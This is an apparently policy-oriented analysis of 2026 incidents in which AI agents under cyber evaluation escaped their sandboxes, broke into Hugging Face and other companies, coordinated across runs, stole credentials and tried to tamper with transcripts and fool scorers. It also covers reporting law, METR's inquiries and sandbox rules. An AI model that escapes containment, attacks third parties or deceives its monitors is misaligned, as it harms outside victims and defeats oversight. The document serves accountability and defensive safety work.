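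Proving why an agent chose to attack is harder. Its reasoning can reveal a plan, but not which part of its training made that plan likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR treats the scope of misbehaviour and its root cause as separate parts of an investigation. To investigate the root cause, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

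The best test would be to run the model again with one condition changed, such as the impossible tasks or the message board. METR couldn't do this with the internal research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, which was a reasonable way to contain the model. OpenAI kept the model's checkpoints in restricted storage, so it could still run such tests in a secure environment.

### Identifiers for agents and runs

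A tester could make attribution easier by labeling every request that leaves the test environment with the tester's name, a contact address and a meaningless run number. A website owner would then know whom to contact, and the tester could use the run number to look up the model and the task without disclosing either in the request. In July, the hostname of OpenAI's mirror served this purpose by accident.

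Identifiers would have helped most in the tests where agents had internet access through the tester's own network. Epoch could have contacted Trajectory within minutes, and the companies whose systems Claude and Gemini entered could have traced the activity to a test if they had checked their logs. Identifiers might affect some results, because a website may block traffic it knows is from an AI test or treat it differently.

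Identifiers would have been much less useful against the July attack. The tester has to add the identifier at a gateway outside the sandbox, since an agent could leave it off. OpenAI's agents got out through the package mirror and then worked from someone else's container, where no such gateway existed. Websites that relay requests might also drop the identifier. A platform therefore couldn't assume that unlabelled traffic came from a human or from an agent that wasn't being tested.

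Someone could also forge an identifier to blame another company. A digital signature would prevent this only if the signing key stays secret. In July, agents stole signing keys from OpenAI's mirror and Hugging Face.

Identifying an agent by its account is less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how intruders ran AI models on METR's account for three weeks. METR found their use hard to distinguish from its own evaluations, which also produce a lot of traffic. If the thieves had used those models to attack somebody, the account records would have pointed to METR. The user accounts in Hugging Face's logs also pointed to innocent people.

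### Records the agents can't change

Reliable records would help in more cases than identifiers would, including when an agent escapes through an unexpected route. Software outside the sandbox can record each command, result and connection and send a copy directly to separate storage. The agents, and any service they can reach, should be unable to edit or delete that copy. Each entry should include the run's identifier.

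Dubach recommends recording agents' actions, tool use, logins and network traffic on one clock. Investigators could then put events from different systems in order without reconstructing the times. One set of records can also expose gaps or changes in another. For example, if a transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a connection to a stranger's server at the same second, the transcript is incomplete or false.

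A recorder on the tester's side can't capture what an agent does from a machine it has taken over elsewhere, so investigators would still need the victim's logs. The tester's records would also contain stolen credentials and private data, which would make them a target.

Responders also have to preserve evidence before they repair anything. When OpenAI took its damaged mirror offline on July 5, it kept a copy of the storage, which is probably why it could later trace the agents' notes back to the spring.

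How long to keep records depends on how long an incident might go unnoticed. The earliest known file that agents wrote to OpenAI's mirror dates from April 20, 90 days before the July 19 alert. Anthropic's earliest break-in also went unnoticed for about three months. A tester that deleted its logs after 90 days would have started losing the earliest evidence just as these investigations began, so a year would be a safer minimum.

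## Who must be told, and who investigates?

People harmed by an evaluation agent often depend on the developer for an explanation, and sometimes for the first warning. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on July 20, 2026, the day it linked the two cases, and told the public a day later. It was much slower in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on June 18, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on September 10.

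### What each audience needs

The owner of an affected system needs a warning within hours, because stolen credentials may still work. The warning should list the accounts, credentials and network addresses involved, with dates. The developer can send it before being certain of the details, and doesn't need to explain why the agent acted as it did.

There may be many such owners. In July they included the people whose tokens the agents used, the Modal customer and the user at Organization 1, as well as Hugging Face. After its own incidents, Anthropic also contacted PyPI, which had hosted the malicious package, and gave it technical traces to look for. Contacting everyone can take time, and although Anthropic tried to notify all three affected organisations on July 27, it still hadn't reached one three days later.

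A regulator needs to know within days whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies have the same weakness. The police may need to know too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so until then the FBI had good reason to look for a human criminal.

The public most urgently needs information they can act on. Hugging Face told its users on July 16 to replace their access tokens, although it didn't yet know who had attacked it. The companies can publish a full account later, once they have checked it, but they should withhold technical details until they have fixed the flaws.

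Other developers need to know what kind of fault to look for in their own tests. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure served this purpose well. Anthropic started its review two days later and had found three break-ins by the following day. But a warning doesn't guarantee a response, since UK AISI began its test with open internet access four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### How long the warnings took

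| Incident | When agents got access | When the developer learned of it | When it notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 |
| OpenAI, Medicare | June 18 | August | September 10 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September |

OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face looks prompt partly because it is measured from a late starting point. The notice came nine days after the agents obtained their first production credentials, and Hugging Face had already cut the agents off by itself. OpenAI's staff had also known since spring that agents were getting online without permission, although they didn't know about the attack.

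The Medicare delay totalled 84 days. OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and reported it 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to discovery. The delay in reporting is harder to justify, even if OpenAI spent it checking what had happened, because a short provisional warning would have let the Australian government start its own checks.

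These dates don't show whether the agent was being evaluated, being trained or doing ordinary work, so we can't assume this was an evaluation incident. The government needed the same warning in each case, but the kind of run affects which safeguards should have been on and which reporting rules might apply.

A fast investigation can be less accurate, as Anthropic found. Its July search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity.

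Anthropic also revised its July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. Anthropic also concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. The September assessment describes worse harm than the July account, because Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

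Publishing in July was still right because it let the affected organisations start repairs and other developers check their contractors. But a first disclosure should cover only which systems the agents reached and when, and leave explanations of the model's behaviour for later.

### What the law requires

Data-breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. In July that could have meant Hugging Face, which didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. Newer AI laws put a duty on the developer as well:

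| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
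| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | The same authorities |

None of these rules makes the developer tell the company its agents attacked.

**California.** SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model can meet that definition without ever being released, so OpenAI's internal research model isn't exempt just because it was internal. The law requires a report for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

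- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

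A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Published accounts of the July attack describe no injuries and no damage on that scale, which leaves only the last category. The agents did use deception. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some succeeded on a small scale. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether the scorer counts as the developer's monitoring.

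It is also unclear whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could point out that agents took control of machines at Hugging Face and later at OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get a passing score and didn't destroy the systems they controlled. Both readings are reasonable, so California may not have required a report of one of the most serious losses of control any developer has disclosed.

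If the incident was reportable, the deadline was August 4, counting from July 20. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public can't use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. That duty covers unreleased models more clearly, but the summaries don't replace prompt notice of an incident.

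New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply in July. Amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's, so a similar attack next year would raise much the same doubts about whether it must be reported. The reporting deadline would be far shorter than California's.

The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July attack would have fitted that wording better because it did not require anyone to have been hurt.

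**The European Union.** The AI Act requires reports from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

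OpenAI has signed the code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. In this case, the deadline would have been July 25. The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly such a breach, but the Act's own list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't require a report unless the theft of code and data seriously harmed property or broke rules on fundamental rights, such as data protection. The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could enforce it only from August 2.

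The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which seems to exclude the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The Act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but played a much smaller part. A developer could therefore have to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack but not the internal model's.

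The exclusion may not cover the internal model if OpenAI built it from one already on the market, because the Commission's guidance treats further development of a model as part of the same model's life cycle. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI had METR remove some details of how it trained and used the internal model.

A better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access by a developer's agent to someone else's system, whether or not the model is on sale. This rule would produce more reports, some of them minor, but regulators would hear about loss of control before it injured anyone.

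### The inquiry at OpenAI

Reporting rules require a developer to tell a regulator that an incident happened, but they don't give anyone outside the company a way to check the developer's explanation. After the July attack, the closest thing to an outside check was the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which they conducted on terms agreed with OpenAI.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be in this set, so it was a poor basis for judging how many there were. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message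 board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, but it tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated from this that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI still controlled the evidence, but it would have had trouble hiding a large group of agents.

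METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Few non-profits could have paid for this analysis themselves. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limits tenfold over the three visits and switched off the cyber classifiers that had been interfering with METR's work.

The inquiry covered seven agreed questions, about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of ExploitGym. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The question is fair, but including it directs attention to the test as a cause, while the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other conditions, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

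METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. That is reassuring about the seven questions, but it doesn't cover the ones METR had agreed not to investigate.

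METR's dependence on AI models for analysis was a separate weakness. Its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The models summarising agents' actions for METR could also be too sympathetic to the agents. In July, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a description that made it look innocent. The model summarising this incident did not make clear that the act was deceptive. A second model, reviewing the case, suggested that the first model's summary might have made it sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

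METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis. Future investigators could reduce this risk by repeating part of the work with another developer's model and having people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

### Should investigators have more power?

Critics of the arrangement think OpenAI had far too much control. It set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence, could cut the text, and can decide whether to invite the same investigators again. The critics especially object to the end date of July 13, which left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. Some think METR should have withdrawn publicly when it couldn't examine the attack's origins, so that OpenAI couldn't claim credit for an independent investigation. Others want a law that forces developers to accept outside investigators after a serious incident.

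METR says it took this approach mainly because its work relies on good relationships with developers and it didn't want to discourage them from sharing information about future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It also values getting involved early. OpenAI was still investigating when METR arrived, and OpenAI staff answered questions and produced more data on request.

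METR disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it reported that OpenAI seems to have left out ExploitGym's second check. If METR had publicly withdrawn, everyone would have had less evidence. But METR's own admission supports the critics' main point, because an investigator worried about being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

Some critics point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, as a model. It can subpoena evidence. The companies involved help establish the facts but don't take part in its analysis, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. That protection would also help with METR's worry, since a developer has less to lose by being open if the findings can't be used against it in such a suit.

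A similar body for AI would need staff who can interpret agents' transcripts and a secure place to run dangerous models. It would also need authority over a wider range of incidents than those that trigger action under current law, or it might have no power to investigate an attack like July's.

### What METR had proposed

METR published its own proposal for investigations on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, developers would keep systematic records of incidents, and the most serious ones would lead to a deeper investigation. Independent researchers would lead that investigation or at least review it closely. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this:

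| What METR proposed | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
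| A check on whether planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal's most demanding idea is an ablation test, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This is the most direct way to test whether a particular kind of training caused the problem, but it could require retraining a very large model.

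Rerunning the existing model takes far fewer resources and can change the conclusions. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence in front of them. Clearer evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. The internal Anthropic model had stopped unprompted in the original incident but carried on in most of the reruns, so anyone who had read only the transcript would have overestimated its restraint. METR could not run such tests on OpenAI's internal model, which OpenAI had closed even to its own researchers.

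METR's proposal allows for narrower first inquiries that give the public basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI succeeded by that standard, since within about seven weeks of the attack it established how many agents took part and how they cooperated. Answering the questions about training and repairs would need a second inquiry with wider access.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, comes closer to the proposal. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said METR would also be able to run the relevant models.

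METR will investigate all four incidents, including the one Anthropic found while preparing the evidence.

By early November, METR had apparently not published any findings from the investigation into the hacking incidents. It had published two other reports about Anthropic that could easily be mistaken for those findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that the more recent one, from November 5, is separate from the investigation.

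The two reports show how much the terms of such work can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

The November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on 11 weeks of work with much greater access. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the cuts, and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss.

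Greater access can therefore leave the public with less to check. METR saw more evidence for the November report, but readers have to take more of it on trust. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is weaker for an incident inquiry, at least when describing what an agent did to another company's systems, because that reveals few trade secrets. Details of training are more sensitive, but a developer could give them unredacted to a regulator, who could judge whether the public version left out anything important.

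## Who is responsible for evaluation infrastructure?

It is hard to hold anyone to account for an incident unless it was clear beforehand who had to prevent it. Evaluations often lack that clarity because one company may supply the model, another the sandbox and a third the tasks. A fair approach is to give each duty to the party that can carry it out:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
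|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its safeguards and who may test it | Deciding where the model can safely run, watching the runs and stopping them |
| Outside tester | The sandbox, network and credentials, if it hosts the test | Checking the isolation before each evaluation and telling every client about a fault |
| Benchmark's author | The tasks, the scoring and any suggested prompts | Marking tasks that may be impossible and stating what isolation they need |
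| Cloud provider | The barriers between customers and the default network settings | Keeping customers apart and acting on reports of abuse |
| Hosting platform | Its own machines, tokens and stored data | Protecting itself and its users against any intruder |

The developer has the broadest duty because only the developer can give outside testers an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

One organisation can have several of these roles. In July, OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and maintained the package mirror, so it can pass little of the blame to ExploitGym's designers. The designers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and their design included a second check that OpenAI seems to have left out. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the benchmark also comes with standard prompts, which a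 company can use unchanged or rewrite. OpenAI's report didn't include the prompt its agents received, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI had changed the standard wording.

Hugging Face had no part in the test. It was responsible for fixing its own flaws, but their existence didn't give anyone the right to exploit them.

### The dispute over Irregular's tests

Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor sets up the environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration of Irregular's environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular at first gave few details. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the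 same fault had affected other clients.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct in November. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that he blamed human error and time pressure and said the company hadn't set up the isolation as intended. He said the fix was simple and took place on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day someone identified the fault, because Claude had reached real systems in April and Gemini in May.

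By Lahav's account, Irregular was responsible for the open connection. The developers could still have caught it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work had overlooked outside evaluations in particular. It also says Anthropic's internal security didn't contribute to the July disclosures, which is true in the narrow sense that the models never had to break out of Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic had let models with reduced safeguards run in a sandbox that nobody had confirmed was closed.

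A contract should say who checks the connection before a run, and it would be safer for both parties to check. It should also say who tells the contractor's other clients about a fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers in late July about the fault they had in common. Each developer decided for itself when to tell the public, and Google was the last to do so.

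OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular. Few other companies do this kind of testing, so dropping Irregular could leave the developers with less outside scrutiny. But a contractor with only about 35 employees, working under time pressure for several large clients, needs closer checking than these clients gave it.

### Who approves, stops and restarts a test?

Before July, OpenAI's published rules dealt mostly with releasing models. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards for deployment. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches "Critical", its highest risk level.

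OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model behind most of the July attack, so it is unclear whether anyone above the research team had to approve the model's ExploitGym runs. OpenAI also hasn't said who approved the July 7 restart.

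OpenAI's planned escalation protocol should make these decisions clearer. The company is sorting worrying behaviour into levels of severity, each with a set response. Examples of such behaviour include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumventing another company's security controls. The protocol will also specify which teams must respond and who decides when to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restore service.

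By June 27, OpenAI's agents had bypassed a boundary and were coordinating across runs. The protocol would probably not have let the on-call staff decide whether to continue, though that depends on severity levels OpenAI hasn't published.

OpenAI was more careful about restarting after the attack than it had been on July 7, when the restart followed the repair of a single service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On August 18, a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next flagship model, were still on hold.

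In November, OpenAI said a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear which ones require the group's review.

Anyone on call should be able to stop a test alone, but restarting it should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for getting the results. A mistaken restart can harm people outside the test, while the tester only loses time if someone stops a run by mistake.

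Even then, the approver can be wrong. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It later reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

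### Written safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to the decision to develop an AI model, as well as to deploy it.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

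According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, the documentation has to cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer.

The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would immediately start a plan to pause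 every affected run.

This last rule could have made a large difference in July. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package mirror. That discovery would have invalidated any argument that the sandbox was safe because the mirror was safe, and the tests couldn't have resumed until somebody had written and defended a new argument.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training. The July attack, however, came from evaluations. OpenAI should extend the procedure to any evaluation with reduced safeguards, since those runs can be just as dangerous.

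A safety case can also rest on a false assumption, as OpenAI's did in September with the assumption that a training run had no live internet access. A dissent report would catch such a mistake only if its author had someone test the assumption. OpenAI has since done more such testing. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes how the company had its strongest models attack their own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

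The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. This seems right, because everyone who now holds a veto is an executive of a company that loses time and money whenever one is used. thezvi would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the controls stop it. Under that rule, the first failed attempt to use the mirror on May 8 would have counted, two months before the attack.

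### Anthropic's pause and its conditions for resuming

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on July 23 and resumed the internal ones after a brief pause. Reuters reports that outside tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks". They had resumed by August 31, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments, and some were still paused at the end of August, pending a manual review or a better monitor.

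Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic moved the high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes. It also built a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal runs found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

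For outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
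- The tester confirms that each challenge is solvable.
- The prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the whole run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model breaks them.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

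The rules respond directly to the mistakes at Irregular. The rule about wording, for example, exists because a false statement about the internet may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real. But Anthropic hasn't explained how it will check that testers comply, and a promise alone might not have stopped a contractor from making a configuration error.

The pause on outside testing covered unreleased models, but it also left out Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to selected partners without cyber safeguards. UK AISI began its test with that model on July 25, two days after Anthropic's halt. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing rules for those partners.

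### When may a test touch a third party?

Companies have long paid security specialists to break into their systems, and these tests follow established rules. The owner first gives written permission. The owner and testers agree on the targets, the dates, the permitted methods and what happens to any data the testers find. Each side names a contact who can stop the test. If the system runs in the cloud, the testers also follow the cloud provider's rules, because a customer can't give permission for the provider. Some companies publish standing permission for anyone to test certain systems within stated limits.

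Hugging Face had not given OpenAI permission to target its systems in the July tests, and the companies whose systems Claude and Gemini entered hadn't given permission either. Human testers can also attack the wrong address by mistake, so careful ones confirm who owns a target before they start. An agent might skip this check or explain away what it finds, so whoever runs the test has to enforce the list of permitted targets from outside the sandbox.

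Testers should get the owner's consent before an agent logs in with someone's credentials, attacks a system, publishes software or contacts a person. The tester and the owner should then agree on limits, on a contact who is available throughout the run, and on who pays if something goes wrong. Consent should not be required for every connection, because reading a public web page or downloading a software package is ordinary use of a service that its owner offers to everyone.

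Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI came close to this arrangement from October 26, after a first round of tests without Epoch's consent. But Epoch could agree only for its own website, and on October 23 an agent had fetched pages through an outside service whose owner had no part in the agreement. A tester that can't predict whom an agent will affect can't get their consent, and should use a simulation or a closed copy instead.

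### Access that nobody intended

Laws against hacking are written for people who choose to break in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that they don't have permission. A model isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer or the tester had the required intent.

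That would be difficult for most of this year's incidents. Bloomberg describes some of the acts under Irregular's tests as "potentially illegal", and Martin wrote in August that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered. The staff who set up the Opus 4.7 test intended to attack a fictional company that happened to share a real one's name. A court could well treat that as a mistake about the target rather than as intent to enter the real company's systems.

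A prosecutor could reply that the developer told the agents to hack, removed their safeguards and accepted the risk that they would attack somebody else, though accepting a risk is usually closer to recklessness than to intent. The prosecutor's argument is stronger if staff learn that agents are entering strangers' systems and let the runs continue. OpenAI's staff knew in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission, but nothing published so far indicates that they knew before July 20 that their own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

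### Who pays for the damage?

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, but doesn't have to show intent. OpenAI's earlier warnings would help Hugging Face show that harm was foreseeable. But US courts often limit negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's own flaws were partly to blame.

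When a contractor is involved, the victim also has to find out who made the mistake, usually without seeing the contract or the transcripts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' secrecy about testing makes liability hard to establish. They propose new documentation and accountability rules, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. One author works at Hugging Face, though the paper appeared a year before the attack.

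The nuclear liability model suits evaluations well. International nuclear conventions make a plant's operator liable to victims even if it wasn't at fault, whichever contractor made the mistake. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would compensate the companies its models entered and then try to recover the money from Irregular. The victims wouldn't have to work out who was responsible under the contract, and they could claim from a company better able to pay than a contractor with 35 employees. Irregular would have less reason to be careful, though, unless the contract made it bear some of the cost.

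Compensation may not make the risk acceptable. thezvi argues that some expected damage from training and experiments is tolerable if OpenAI could afford to pay for all of it and did so, but not if the damage could be unlimited. The essay also quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks developers must guarantee that they won't interfere with other businesses, however difficult that is. Heelan's position is closer to the rules for human security testers, who can't break into a company without permission and offer to pay afterward. But no sandbox can fully guarantee this, so developers need a duty to pay for harm as well as to prevent it.

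Some proposals would limit liability to the worst cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one developer's policy blueprint, which includes liability for severe harms and no blanket exemption. The institute thinks the other obligations depend on this liability to have consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle. A standard based on severe harm might not have covered the July attack.

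### What would outside oversight have changed in July?

Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI would probably have had the best chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will give outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In June, such an evaluator could have seen the message board and objected to the July 7 restart. But OpenAI's own staff had seen the board, so access alone might not have been enough. The evaluator would also have needed the power to stop the run or the freedom to warn someone outside the company.

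Six companies signed the accord on September 29. They voluntarily committed to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team oversee these controls, pay for or otherwise arrange an outside assessment, and name an independent board committee to receive the findings. OpenAI already had a board committee in July. An outside assessment might have revealed that OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running in its cyber evaluations, if the assessor had looked at evaluations.

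The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A common rule for checking sandboxes should be easier to defend than an agreement about the pace of development, and it would help more with incidents like July's.

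Illinois's SB 315 does not require audits until 2028, which is too late to settle directly who is responsible. An audit last spring could have found the shared credential for the mirror, but it would probably have missed the mirror's unknown flaws unless the auditor had used a strong model to look for them.

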